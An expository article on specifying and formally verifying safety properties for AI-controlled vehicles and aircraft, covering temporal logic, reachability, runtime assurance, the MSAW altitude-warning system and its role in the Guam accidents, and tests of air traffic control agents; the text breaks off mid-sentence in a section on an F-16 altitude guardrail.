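# Safety properties of AI-controlled cars and aircraft: how they are specified and formally checked

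## What a safety property is and how it is written and checked

A safety property is a requirement that some bad event never happens while a system runs, such as a car colliding or an aircraft descending below a set altitude. Engineers and regulators have long written such requirements in ordinary prose. Prose is not enough when a neural network controls the vehicle or advises the pilot, because nobody can tell from the network's numerical weights how it will behave in situations its developers never tested.

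Formal verification uses mathematics instead of prose. It needs a model, which is a set of equations or a program describing how the vehicle moves and how its controller reacts, and a specification, which states the requirement in a language with exact rules. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes two possible outcomes. Either every possible run of the model meets the specification, or the check produces a counterexample, which is a specific run that violates it. In practice, a check can also end without an answer.

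### Safety and liveness

The term "safety property" comes from work on computer programs. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wanted to prove that several processes running at once would not interfere with one another. He separated two kinds of statement that need different proofs. A safety property states that something will not happen, while a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that the words "safety" and "liveness" came from Petri nets, an older notation for concurrent processes.

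Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They work with traces. A trace is the record of a system's states over time in one run, and they treat it as an infinite sequence. A property is then simply a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces lie in the set. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a trace $\sigma$. A set $P$ is a safety property if, for every trace $\sigma$ outside $P$,

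$$\exists i\ \ \forall \beta:\ \ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

In words: a trace that breaks the requirement does so at some identifiable point, and no continuation $\beta$ can repair it. $P$ is a liveness property if, for every finite stretch $\alpha$,

$$\exists \beta:\ \ \alpha\beta \in P,$$

so that whatever has happened up to now, some continuation would still satisfy the requirement.

"Never collide" is a safety property because a finite trace is enough to show a violation. If a car hits a lorry in the twelfth minute, the first twelve minutes of the trace prove that it collided, whatever happens later. "Eventually arrive" is not a safety property, because no finite trace can rule out a later arrival. Even a car that has stood in a car park for ten hours may still set off. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since "arrive within 40 minutes" is violated once 40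 minutes pass without an arrival. Some requirements that sound like progress are therefore safety properties in the formal sense.

Safety properties are not enough on their own, because a useless system can satisfy them. A car that never moves, for example, satisfies "never hit a stationary obstacle". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so "never collide" is usually only half of the intended specification. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the common remedy, a reach-avoid requirement, which requires the system to reach the target within a time $T$ and stay in the safe states until then.

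Industry uses the word "safety" more loosely. Sogokon and colleagues note that an engineering company's safety specification may include deadlines, stability or the absence of oscillations. They also distinguish functional safety, which concerns hazards from hardware and software failures, from nominal safety, which concerns the vehicle's decisions when nothing has failed. Collision avoidance, as researchers usually formalise it, is a nominal safety property, so a proof of it does not cover what happens when a sensor fails.

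### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. Its symbol $\square$ means "always" and $\lozenge$ means "eventually", each with a time window attached, and $\neg$ means "not". The requirement on the car becomes

$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ \neg\,\text{collision}$$

and the requirement on the aircraft, with $h$ for its altitude and $h_{\min}$ for the floor, becomes

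$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ (h \ge h_{\min}).$$

A formula of this kind is true or false of a given trace. For many purposes a yes or no is too little, since an aircraft that clears the floor by a hand's breadth gets the same verdict as one that clears it by a mile. STL therefore also has a robustness value, a number that is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, build it up from the parts of the formula. A comparison such as $h \ge h_{\min}$ contributes the difference $h - h_{\min}$. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "always" takes the smallest value over the time window. For the altitude floor this gives

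$$\rho = \min_{t}\,\bigl(h(t) - h_{\min}\bigr).$$

Suppose the floor is 500 ft and the aircraft's recorded altitudes are 1,200, 900 and 650 ft. These are 700, 400 and 150 ft above the floor, and the robustness value is the smallest of these differences, 150 ft. If the last reading had been 480 ft, the value would have been −20 ft.

Donzé and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies a formula with robustness value $\rho$, every trace that differs from it by less than $\rho$ at all times also satisfies the formula. So an altimeter error of up to 100 ft at every reading could not have changed the verdict on this flight.

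The value also doesn't show how long the aircraft flew low. It is 150 ft whether the aircraft dipped to 650 ft once or spent the whole flight there. Donzé and colleagues join the readings by straight lines, so with only three readings, a brief plunge between two of them would not affect the value. And if a formula combines an altitude in feet with a separation in metres, "and" compares the numbers without their units, so the choice of units can decide which requirement looks closer to failing.

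### Doomed states

For the car, let $d$ be the distance to a wall ahead, so that a collision means $d \le 0$. The robustness value of "always not collision" is then the smallest distance the car has had from the wall. This value can be well above zero even when the car can no longer avoid a collision.

A car at speed $v$ that brakes with constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 8 m/s², that is 900/16, or about 56 m. At this speed, a car 50 m from the wall with no room to swerve has not collided, and its robustness value so far is 50 m. Yet even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall 2.5 seconds later at 10 m/s. Every state in those 2.5 seconds is free of collision, although the car can no longer avoid one.

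In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which a collision follows whatever the system does next, according to a definition by Fraichard and Asama quoted in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020). Such states also occur in tests of current driving models. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts an object into a car's path, counts a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² would prevent it within four seconds. At the shortest look-ahead time, half a second, collisions were unavoidable by this test in 22% of the samples in one of its two data sets and 28% in the other.

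Telling the controller to avoid collision states is not enough. As *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains, a controller can avoid them at every step and still reach a state from which every command leads to a collision state.

The same gap appears in proofs. To prove that a bad event never happens, one looks for an invariant, a condition on the state that holds at every moment of every run. Lamport's method is to show that the condition is true at the start, and that whenever it is true, it stays true after one more step of the system. For the condition "the car has not hit the wall", the first part is easy but the second fails, because a car one metre from the wall at 30 m/s satisfies the condition but hits the wall within a tenth of a second. Perhaps no real run ever reaches that state, but the condition does not rule it out.

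A stronger condition does. Require that the distance exceed the stopping distance, and call the difference the margin:

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{16} > 0.$$

Under full braking, $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$, and the stopping distance $v^2/16$ shrinks at the rate $2v \cdot 8/16 = v$. The margin $m$ therefore stays constant until the car stops, and since $d$ is never smaller than $m$, the car stops short of the wall. The driver may use up margin by braking late or accelerating, as long as full braking begins before $m$ reaches zero. At 50 m the condition allows speeds below about 28.3 m/s, so the car that could not avoid the wall was going just under 2 m/s too fast.

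The states with $m > 0$ form a control-invariant set, meaning that from each state in the set, some available control keeps the system inside it forever. The controller still has to choose such a control. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, derive the same set for a car with one unit of braking power, apart from the borderline case of a car that stops exactly at the wall. It is the largest set of its kind, so no control can keep the car safe from a state outside it. For more complicated vehicles, engineers often use a smaller set. The controller must then avoid some states from which it could have kept the vehicle safe, which reduces performance but not safety.

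### The network, the closed loop and the running system

One can state a property at different places, and the choice largely decides what a successful check is worth.

The narrowest safety properties cover only the neural network. An input-output property requires the network's output to satisfy a given condition for every input in a given region. For example, it might require the network to command braking of at least 7 m/s² whenever the distance input is between 40 and 60 m and the speed input is between 28 and 30 m/s. This property doesn't describe the road or the car, so a checker needs only the network's weights. However, a network can satisfy the property while the car at 50 m and 30 m/s still hits the wall, because the property doesn't restrict how the car got there.

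"Never collide" is a property of the closed loop, which consists of the controller, the vehicle it steers and the surroundings, each acting on the others. The network's command changes the speed, and the new speed is part of the network's next input. The loop can have faults even when every part looks right by itself. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving vehicle with a planner that drew the path, a safety system that braked hard when the vehicle strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited the steering rate at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the limit made the vehicle stray towards the barrier. The safety system then slowed the vehicle, which tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The cause was an unlucky choice of parameters for the geometry of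 the planned paths, and testing each component alone would not have revealed it.

The third place is the running vehicle, where software evaluates the formula on the trace as the vehicle produces it. Donzé and colleagues stress that such monitoring needs no model, only a process with observable behaviour, so it works on systems whose internals are secret or too complex to model. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the trace. The result applies only to that trace, and for the formula "always not collision", the monitor reports a violation only once the car has collided. To prevent violations, a monitor has to check instead whether the vehicle's state is in a control-invariant set.

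### Ways of checking

Deductive proof works as in the wall example. Someone finds a condition that holds at the start, that the system's motion preserves and that excludes the bad event. Finding this condition is the hard part, and a computer can then check each step of the argument. One proof covers infinitely many states, and with $a$ in place of 8 it also covers every possible braking strength. Differential dynamic logic (dL) extends this style of proof to systems that mix program steps with continuous motion, and Sogokon and colleagues mention that special-purpose provers have been used in work on European train control and the separation of road vehicles.

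Another approach is to compute a reachable set, which contains all states that the system can get into from given starting states. For example, cars that start between 60 and 70 m from a wall at 28 to 30 m/s and brake fully stop between 3.75 and 21 m from the wall, so none of them hits it. When the system includes a neural network, the exact set usually can't be computed, so tools compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. No car can hit the wall if this larger set doesn't reach it. If the set does reach the wall, there may be a real collision, or the overlap may come only from the extra states. In this example, widening the range of stopping positions by 5 m on each side would cause a false alarm, because the range would then extend past the wall.

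The computation can also run backwards, from the collision states to all the states that lead to them. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, use this to find the states from which a vehicle can keep an "always" formula true, by excluding those from which a violation is unavoidable. The usual method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, solves an equation for a function whose sign distinguishes the excluded states from the rest. The computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains neural networks to approximate the function for systems with up to 13 state variables. Several of these networks learn only a non-negative correction, which the software subtracts from the distance to the obstacle,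 so the predicted safe set cannot include the obstacle itself, however badly the network has learned. The set can still include states from which a collision is unavoidable if the correction is too small. Another method, which takes less computation, uses a control barrier function, a function like the margin $m$ that a controller can always keep from falling below zero. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), such functions generally capture only part of the safe set and are difficult to construct for nonlinear systems.

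Falsification is a search for a counterexample rather than a proof. A tool simulates a run, computes its robustness value, and then changes the inputs, such as a gust of wind or the braking of a car in front, to try to lower that value. If one gust pattern leaves an aircraft 150 ft above the floor and a slightly different one leaves it 90 ft above, the tool changes the pattern further in the same direction. A value below zero is a violation that engineers can replay and study. The method needs only an executable model. In a yearly falsification competition, participants look for inputs that break requirements in STL or a related logic (Khandait, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026*). A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, because the tool may not have tried the inputs that cause one.

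Runtime assurance leaves the learned controller unchecked and puts a checked supervisor between it and the vehicle. The supervisor passes the controller's commands through while the state is well inside a control-invariant set and overrides them near the edge. In the wall example, it would apply full braking as $m$ approaches zero. Hobbs and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee then holds whatever the main controller is, so nobody has to repeat the proof after retraining the network. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) thought it unrealistic to expect that every part of an autonomous vehicle would ever be verified, and saw this kind of supervision as one of the most plausible ways forward. For the guarantee to hold, the vehicle must start inside the set, and the supervisor must measure the state correctly and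 act early enough. If it checks ten times a second, a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m between checks, and the threshold has to allow for that distance. The supervisor also needs an emergency action that works, which is simple for a car but harder for an aircraft because it cannot stop in flight.

### Sound, complete, and true of a model

A checker is sound if the property holds of the model whenever the checker returns "safe", and complete if it returns "safe" whenever the property holds. Checking with an oversized reachable set is sound but incomplete, since it never misses a collision but sometimes reports one that cannot occur. Treating a failed falsification search as proof of safety would be unsound, although any counterexample the search finds is a genuine run of the model. Donzé and colleagues note that verification is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine program steps with continuous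 motion. No algorithm can therefore be sound, complete and certain to finish on all of them, and a checker used in a safety argument should give up one of the other two properties rather than soundness.

Small gaps in a method can easily undo a safety guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that checking a predicted trajectory at a finite number of moments does not strictly prove that it stays safe between them, though they consider this check good enough for most practical purposes. Choi and colleagues train their network with a penalty for classifying an unsafe state as safe, which makes that error rarer but does not rule it out.

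Even a sound and complete checker establishes only whether the model satisfies the property, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues and Hobbs and colleagues both point out. In the wall example, the proof assumed braking at 8 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 90 m to stop from 30 m/s. If it starts to brake at 60 m, which is inside the proven set, it hits the wall at about 17 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking was false on the wet road. If the designer instead assumes only that the deceleration is between 5 and 8 m/s², the safe set shrinks to the states with $d > v^2/10$. The new guarantee holds on both roads, but on the dry one the car must brake much earlier than before.

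The same problem is harder with other road users, because no equation determines what they will do. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) computes the doomed states for an automated car that meets a human driver. If the model allows the human to do anything their car is physically capable of, the doomed region is largest and the automated car has to keep far away. If the human is turning left and the model restricts their steering and acceleration accordingly, the region is smaller and the automated car can come closer, but this smaller region is valid only as long as the human actually turns left.

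## Altitude and separation thresholds in air traffic control

The formulas so far used a single number for the altitude floor, but over real terrain the floor has to follow the ground. US air traffic control has used computers to compare aircraft altitudes with such a floor since the 1970s. Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW), a program in the ground radar system, alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, meaning accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually without realising how low it is. MSAW involves no machine learning and cannot steer aircraft, but its rule is short enough to write out, and investigators have documented accidents both with the program switched off and with it working as designed.

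### The warning rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Its *Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW)* (1976) describes a program that divides the area around an airport into squares 2 miles on a side and stores the height of the highest known obstacle in each. The program makes three checks on every aircraft whose transponder reports its altitude. The aircraft must be at least 500 ft above the highest obstacle in the square below it. It must also be predicted to stay at least 300 ft above the obstacles for the next 30 seconds if it keeps its heading and its rate of climb or descent. Finally, a 5-degree climb (about 530 ft per nautical mile), begun immediately, must be enough to keep it above the minimum safe altitude. Like the stopping-distance condition for the car, this last check tests whether an escape is still possible.

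The floor would be useless on final approach, because the aircraft is descending towards the ground on purpose. The program instead uses the minimum descent altitude, the lowest altitude to which a pilot may descend without seeing the runway. It alerts if the aircraft is 100 ft below that altitude, or will be 200 ft below it within 15 seconds. This check stops about 2 miles from the runway.

Let $c$ be the aircraft's height above the highest obstacle in its present square, and $c_{30}$ the smallest such height along the path predicted for the next 30 seconds, both in feet. Let $A$ mean that the alert is on. Leaving out the climb check and the approach rule, the requirement on the program in STL is

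$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ \bigl((c < 500\ \lor\ c_{30} < 300)\ \rightarrow\ A\bigr),$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\rightarrow$ means "if … then".

Suppose the highest obstacle in every square along the route reaches 1,800 ft. The floor is then 2,300 ft for the present altitude and 2,100 ft for the predicted one. An aircraft at 3,000 ft, descending at 1,500 ft/min, will be at 2,250 ft in 30 seconds. That is below 2,300 ft but above 2,100 ft, so the look-ahead check does not yet trigger an alert. The alert comes six seconds later, when the aircraft passes 2,850 ft and is 42 seconds from being level with the top of the obstacle. If it were descending from 3,000 ft at 2,000 ft/min instead, its predicted altitude would be 2,000 ft and the alert would already be on.

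A 500 ft buffer in the look-ahead would have triggered the alert eight seconds earlier, but it would also have triggered alerts for more aircraft whose pilots were about to level off safely, since the program has no information about their intentions. The FAA's *Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW) En Route Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (E-MSAW)* (1991) gives this reason for the extra allowance in predictions on approach, where descent rates change often. The same circular describes a version of the software that keeps a score for each aircraft, adding two points for a radar scan with a violation and subtracting one for a clean scan. The alert triggers at two points for a violation at the present altitude and at three for a predicted violation, so a single bad prediction does not trigger it.

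The 2-mile squares, the two buffers and the 30 seconds also appear in the 1991 circular and in *Safety Recommendation* (2006), a letter to the FAA from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. Neither document establishes what a particular airport uses now, because both are old and the FAA has adjusted the program's parameters at individual sites. The FAA's *Section 6. Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)*, part of its instructions for terminal radar facilities, requires managers to keep the terrain maps current and lets them temporarily switch MSAW off when it would interfere with operational priorities.

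The centres that handle aircraft between airports use a different rule. According to the 1991 circular, their software projects each track two minutes ahead, compares it with polygons that each have their own minimum altitude, and repeats the test every 12 seconds. It alerts when two out of three tests find a violation.

### An alert is not a guarantee

The formula above is a requirement on a computer program. The requirement that matters to the passengers is

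$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ (c > 0),$$

or a more precise version of it that uses the actual ground under the aircraft. The program can satisfy its own formula in every run while aircraft fly into hills. To get from the alert to a safe aircraft, a controller has to notice it, judge it to be real and radio the crew, and the crew then has to climb in time. The FAA leaves responsibility for a safe altitude with the pilot throughout. Other systems take these steps away from people by enforcing the floor, as one fitted to F-16 fighters does.

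The program also cannot process an aircraft that lacks a working altitude transponder or is below radar coverage. Aircraft flying under visual flight rules, whose pilots avoid the ground by looking out, get the service only on request. Because the radar antenna needs time to turn, the computer takes about 10 seconds to establish that an aircraft has changed course or begun to descend. In the example, an aircraft flying level at 2,350 ft is above both floors, but if it suddenly dives at 3,000 ft/min, it reaches the height of the obstacle in 11 seconds.

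### Guam and the cost of false alarms

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 crashed on approach to runway 6L at Guam. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. Guam's radar facility had a Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW) system, but it could not have alerted anyone to this flight because the facility had restricted it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out.

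Staff inhibited the warnings deliberately. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) records that they prepared the change in March 1993 to get rid of numerous false alarms, reportedly as a temporary measure until somebody found a better one. The change took effect in February 1995. An evaluation in July 1995 noted that the warnings were inhibited, and a new version of the software kept the setting in 1996.

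According to the NTSB's findings, which the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces, the probable cause was that the captain briefed and flew the approach inadequately and the other two crew members failed to monitor him effectively. The board named the inhibited warning as a contributing factor. As originally set up, MSAW would have alerted the radar controller about 64 seconds before impact, which the board judged long enough for the controller to call the tower, the tower to call the crew, and the crew to act.

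The FAA restored the system on 23 August 1997, after adjusting it to reduce excessive alarms. Guam still averaged 18 nuisance alarms a day that October, according to the NTSB's chronology. At that rate, its controllers would have had more than 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash.

Five years later, on 17 December 2002, Philippine Airlines flight 110 also came in too low towards the same runway. It struck power lines at the top of Nimitz Hill and cleared the houses and ground by about 30 ft. This time MSAW was on. According to the NTSB's 2006 letter, it showed the approach controller a visual alert for 75 seconds, with a five-second tone at the start. She heard the tone but did not contact the tower or the crew, because she wrongly believed that a second alarm would sound if the danger persisted. She also told investigators that the alerts "go off all the time". A warning system on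 board saved the aircraft. The board's view that 64 seconds would have been enough in 1997 looks optimistic, since the alert in 2002 lasted longer and neither controller acted on it.

Eleven accidents prompted the letter. Ten were apparently controlled flight into terrain, and one was a mid-air collision. In several of them, the software gave timely warning but the controllers did not pass it on. When investigators asked why, controllers repeatedly cited the number of unwarranted alarms. Near Julian, California, in 2004, a pilot accepted a descent clearance that a controller had intended for an aircraft with a similar call sign. The en-route centre's software alerted seconds after the aircraft left 8,000 ft, but the controller there saw no reason to call the facility now handling the flight. That facility used the terminal rule, which produced its first alert only at 6,400 ft. Its two controllers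 said they had not noticed the alert, and the aircraft hit the ground at 5,500 ft.

Relaxing the rule to reduce false alarms can delay warnings of real danger. At Houston in November 2004, a Gulfstream jet on an instrument approach in poor visibility struck a light pole. The controller responded promptly, but MSAW had given only 11.5 seconds of warning. FAA staff told investigators that they had set the approach parameters to avoid alarms for aircraft that routinely fly low visual approaches. The software could not distinguish these from instrument approaches, so the warning came late for the jet, which had sunk too low in cloud.

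Changing the threshold in either direction reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better information can reduce both. The NTSB therefore recommended changes to minimise unwarranted alerts, and suggested finer terrain maps and separate settings for visual and instrument approaches. It also asked the FAA to redesign the alerts to reliably capture controllers' attention, for example by continuing the tone until the controller clicks on the aircraft. But it warned that more prominent alarms would not work unless false alarms became rarer.

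### Separation, maintained and ensured

Controllers also keep aircraft apart from each other. En route, the minimum in the basic course for British controllers is 5 NM laterally or 1,000 ft vertically, as Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, explain. For every pair of aircraft, with $d$ for the lateral distance in nautical miles and $\Delta h$ for the difference in altitude in feet, the requirement is

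$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ (d \ge 5\ \lor\ |\Delta h| \ge 1000).$$

The robustness value of an "or" is the larger of its two parts. Since one part is in nautical miles and the other in feet, it makes sense to divide each by its minimum first:

$$\rho = \min_t\ \max\left(\frac{d}{5}-1,\ \frac{|\Delta h|}{1000}-1\right).$$

Two aircraft 4 NM apart with 1,200 ft between their altitudes have a score of 0.2, so they are separated. If the upper aircraft descends 300 ft, the score falls to −0.1 and separation is lost. The aircraft are still far from colliding, and the onboard equipment that tells pilots how to avoid a collision uses much smaller distances.

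NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, teaches its trainees a stricter requirement. They must not only maintain separation but ensure it, so that the minima would still hold if they gave no further instructions. Two aircraft flying towards each other at the same level, 40 NM apart and each at 8 NM a minute, are separated, but they will be within 5 NM of each other in just over two minutes unless somebody intervenes. If the controller has already moved one to a level 1,000 ft above the other, separation is ensured, and a failed radio or a distracted controller would not endanger them.

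The states in which separation is ensured form a control-invariant set, as in the example of the car and the wall, with "no further instructions" in the role of full braking. A controller who stays inside this set can always keep the aircraft separated by giving no further instructions.

### AI controllers in a trainee's exam

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, develops software agents that issue air traffic control instructions to simulated aircraft. It tests them in a digital twin, a simulation built from operational data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which covers the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. An agent can control chosen sectors while recorded or live traffic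 fills the rest.

Aircraft of the same type climb and descend differently because their weights, pilots and airlines' procedures differ. The twin therefore replaces the fixed speeds, thrust and drag of a standard performance model with values drawn from a statistical model trained on past flights. Agents receive a wind forecast but not data on the actual wind that moves the aircraft. The software counts losses of separation and computes indicators of ensured separation, fuel use, route efficiency, the number of instructions and whether aircraft leave the sector as agreed.

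However, Carvell and colleagues relied on instructors for their main assessment. They adapted the five-month basic course for NATS trainees, which meets the regulator's requirements and uses a fictional sector called Medway. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises, and the exam consists of three unseen 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches each run and grades the agent on a four-point scale for safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor then decides whether each competency is satisfactory, and the agent must pass all of them. The agents' exam does not cover radio communication or human factors.

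Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the test. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers based on interviews with controllers and on training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of waypoints and levels, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust them to make the plans safer and more efficient. Neither is a neural network. Pepper and colleagues mention other agents that use reinforcement learning, but the published grades cover only Hawk and Falcon.

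Carvell and colleagues report the assessor's final grades, shown here as "pass" for satisfactory and "fail" for unsatisfactory.

| Agent and date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Falcon, January 2025 | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Hawk improved after its developers changed its rules in response to the written reports, for instance to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors' comments state that aircraft stayed separated throughout, so a monitor for the separation formula would have found no violation. The assessors noted several situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation, meaning that it had not made sure the aircraft would stay apart if something went wrong. For Hawk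 they counted six such failures and one unsafe clearance.

### Why the exam is not a proof

Three half-hour runs are a very small sample of what can happen in a sector. If losses of separation occurred at random at a constant rate, 90 minutes without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above two an hour, which is far more than any air traffic service could tolerate. The exercises are deliberately difficult, so they reveal more than 90 minutes of ordinary traffic would, but no number of them can cover every arrangement of aircraft, wind and pilot delay. Passing this exam only qualifies human trainees for more advanced training.

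The grades depend on the instructor's judgement. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The instructors agreed far more than they would by chance, and about as much on agents as on trainees, but a borderline candidate could still score higher with one instructor than with another.

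The results also apply to simulated traffic, not real traffic. When the twin replayed the exam exercises, between 92% and 100% of aircraft, depending on the exercise, stayed within 500 ft and 2.5 NM of their tracks in the training college's simulator. Instructors considered discrepancies of that size unlikely to change which aircraft come into conflict, although they are half of each separation minimum. Real traffic is harder to reproduce. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's most likely prediction of the descent rate was wrong by 566 ft/min on average, compared with 1,009 ft/min for the standard model. Even the smaller error would exceed the vertical minimum if it lasted two minutes. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to assure the twin for its intended use and state that they do not yet claim to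 have done so.

Pepper and colleagues argue that automated methods, including formal ones, are insufficient on their own because they cannot capture a trained controller's judgement of a situation. This is mainly an objection to the specification. A proof that an agent satisfies the separation formula would be useful, but Hawk and Falcon show that an agent can satisfy it in every exam run and still control traffic in a way that instructors consider unsafe. Part of what the instructors want can be stated precisely, such as the condition that separation would continue for the next 15 minutes without further instructions, which another Bluebird agent checks.

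### Mallard

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a rules-based agent that simulates its plans in the digital twin before issuing instructions. It is designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a lane 3.5 NM to either side of its centreline, so the two lanes are 7 NM apart. If aircraft in both lanes stay within 1 NM of their intended positions, at least 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 NM remains between them. This part of the safety argument is a short proof that holds for every wind, speed and delay, provided that the aircraft stay within that 1 NM tolerance.

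Every few seconds, Mallard takes the current state of the sector, adds the aircraft due within 15 minutes, and gives each one the most efficient plan it could fly if it were alone. It then simulates all the plans together for up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind and pilot response. It also simulates a 15-minute loss of radio contact in which every aircraft continues along its lane. A plan that would lead to a conflict during the radio failure counts as unsafe, even if a later instruction would have prevented the conflict. This is much the same test the instructors apply when they ask whether separation is ensured.

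When the simulation predicts conflicts, Mallard starts with the earliest and tries standard solutions in ranked order. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, the preferred solution is to move each into the lane on its left, or each into the lane on its right. Other solutions are to send one aircraft lower or higher, to let the two exchange levels while laterally apart, or to match their speeds and have one follow the other. Mallard inserts the change into the plans and simulates the whole sector again, because moving two aircraft may bring one of them into conflict with a third. If a conflict remains, it tries to solve that one as well. If it can't, it undoes the latest change and tries the next solution on the list. It accepts the first plan for which no simulation shows a conflict.

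The search stops after three changes. Each change is chosen from five solutions, so there are at most 125 combinations, which keeps the search fast. But it can miss a safe plan that needs a fourth change. In the published version, the limit applies to the whole sector, so the search would fail if there were four unrelated conflicts within the hour, unless one change happened to solve two of them. Kent and colleagues chose the limit during testing and note that it can be raised.

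If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. The published algorithm returns this fallback manoeuvre without simulating it first, whereas in runtime assurance the emergency action is the part engineers must check most carefully. Kent and colleagues count any use of the fallback as a failure in their tests.

Mallard's simulations do not prove that an accepted plan is safe, because each follows one sampled combination of wind, aircraft performance and pilot behaviour, and a conflict could arise in a combination that was not sampled. To rule this out, Mallard would have to compute each aircraft's reachable set under the permitted variations and show that no two sets come too close. Such sets grow with time, and over an hour they could become so large that hardly any plan would pass, even if it were safe. Sampling avoids these false alarms.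 The method also assumes that crews comply with instructions and that no severe weather closes the lanes. Mallard has not yet been tested on the full exam, only in walkthroughs with controllers and early tests on a few simple scenarios, in which it resolved conflicts without causing new ones.

Project Bluebird is also exploring how agents could propose instructions for a human controller to approve. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports studies of how controllers assess explanations of Hawk's and Falcon's decisions. Safety in this arrangement depends on whether the controller can recognise a bad proposal in time, much as it depends on a controller's response to an MSAW alert.

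### SMART leaves separation to humans

The FAA's new AI tool does not perform this task. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reported that the agency launched Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) at three major airports around Washington, DC, on 21 September 2026. The software combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours, days or weeks ahead and suggest changes to routes and schedules. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, its purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations rather than improve safety.

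SMART's users are traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across the whole airspace, not the controllers who talk to pilots. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads the company building the software, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that controllers remain in charge of keeping aircraft apart. The FAA says that SMART cannot take control of aircraft and that staff review every recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of the airports, nevertheless objected to testing what he called an unproven system on his constituents.

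SMART issues no instructions to aircraft, so the separation formula is not a requirement on the software. A poor recommendation could still make a controller's task harder by sending too many flights through one sector at once. Controllers would then have to keep those flights apart, and WWNO reported that the workforce is thousands of certified controllers short, with many working mandatory overtime.

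## An altitude floor enforced on an F-16 in flight

A ground-based altitude alert helps only if a controller passes it on and the pilot then climbs. Software on board can avoid both steps by changing the pilot's commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a program of this kind, Guardrails, which they tested on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. It is a form of runtime assurance, with a human pilot in the role of the unchecked controller. The altitude requirement is

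$$h(x) = H - H_{\min} \ge 0,$$

where $x$ is the state of the aircraft, $H$ its altitude and $H_{\min}$ the floor. Here $h$ is the clearance above the floor, so it is negative when the aircraft is below it.

### How far above the floor to act

An aircraft can't stop sinking at once. Suppose it is sinking at 100 ft/s, that two seconds pass before a recovery takes effect, and that the aircraft then accelerates upwards at a net 1 g, or 32.2 ft/s². Before it levels off, it loses

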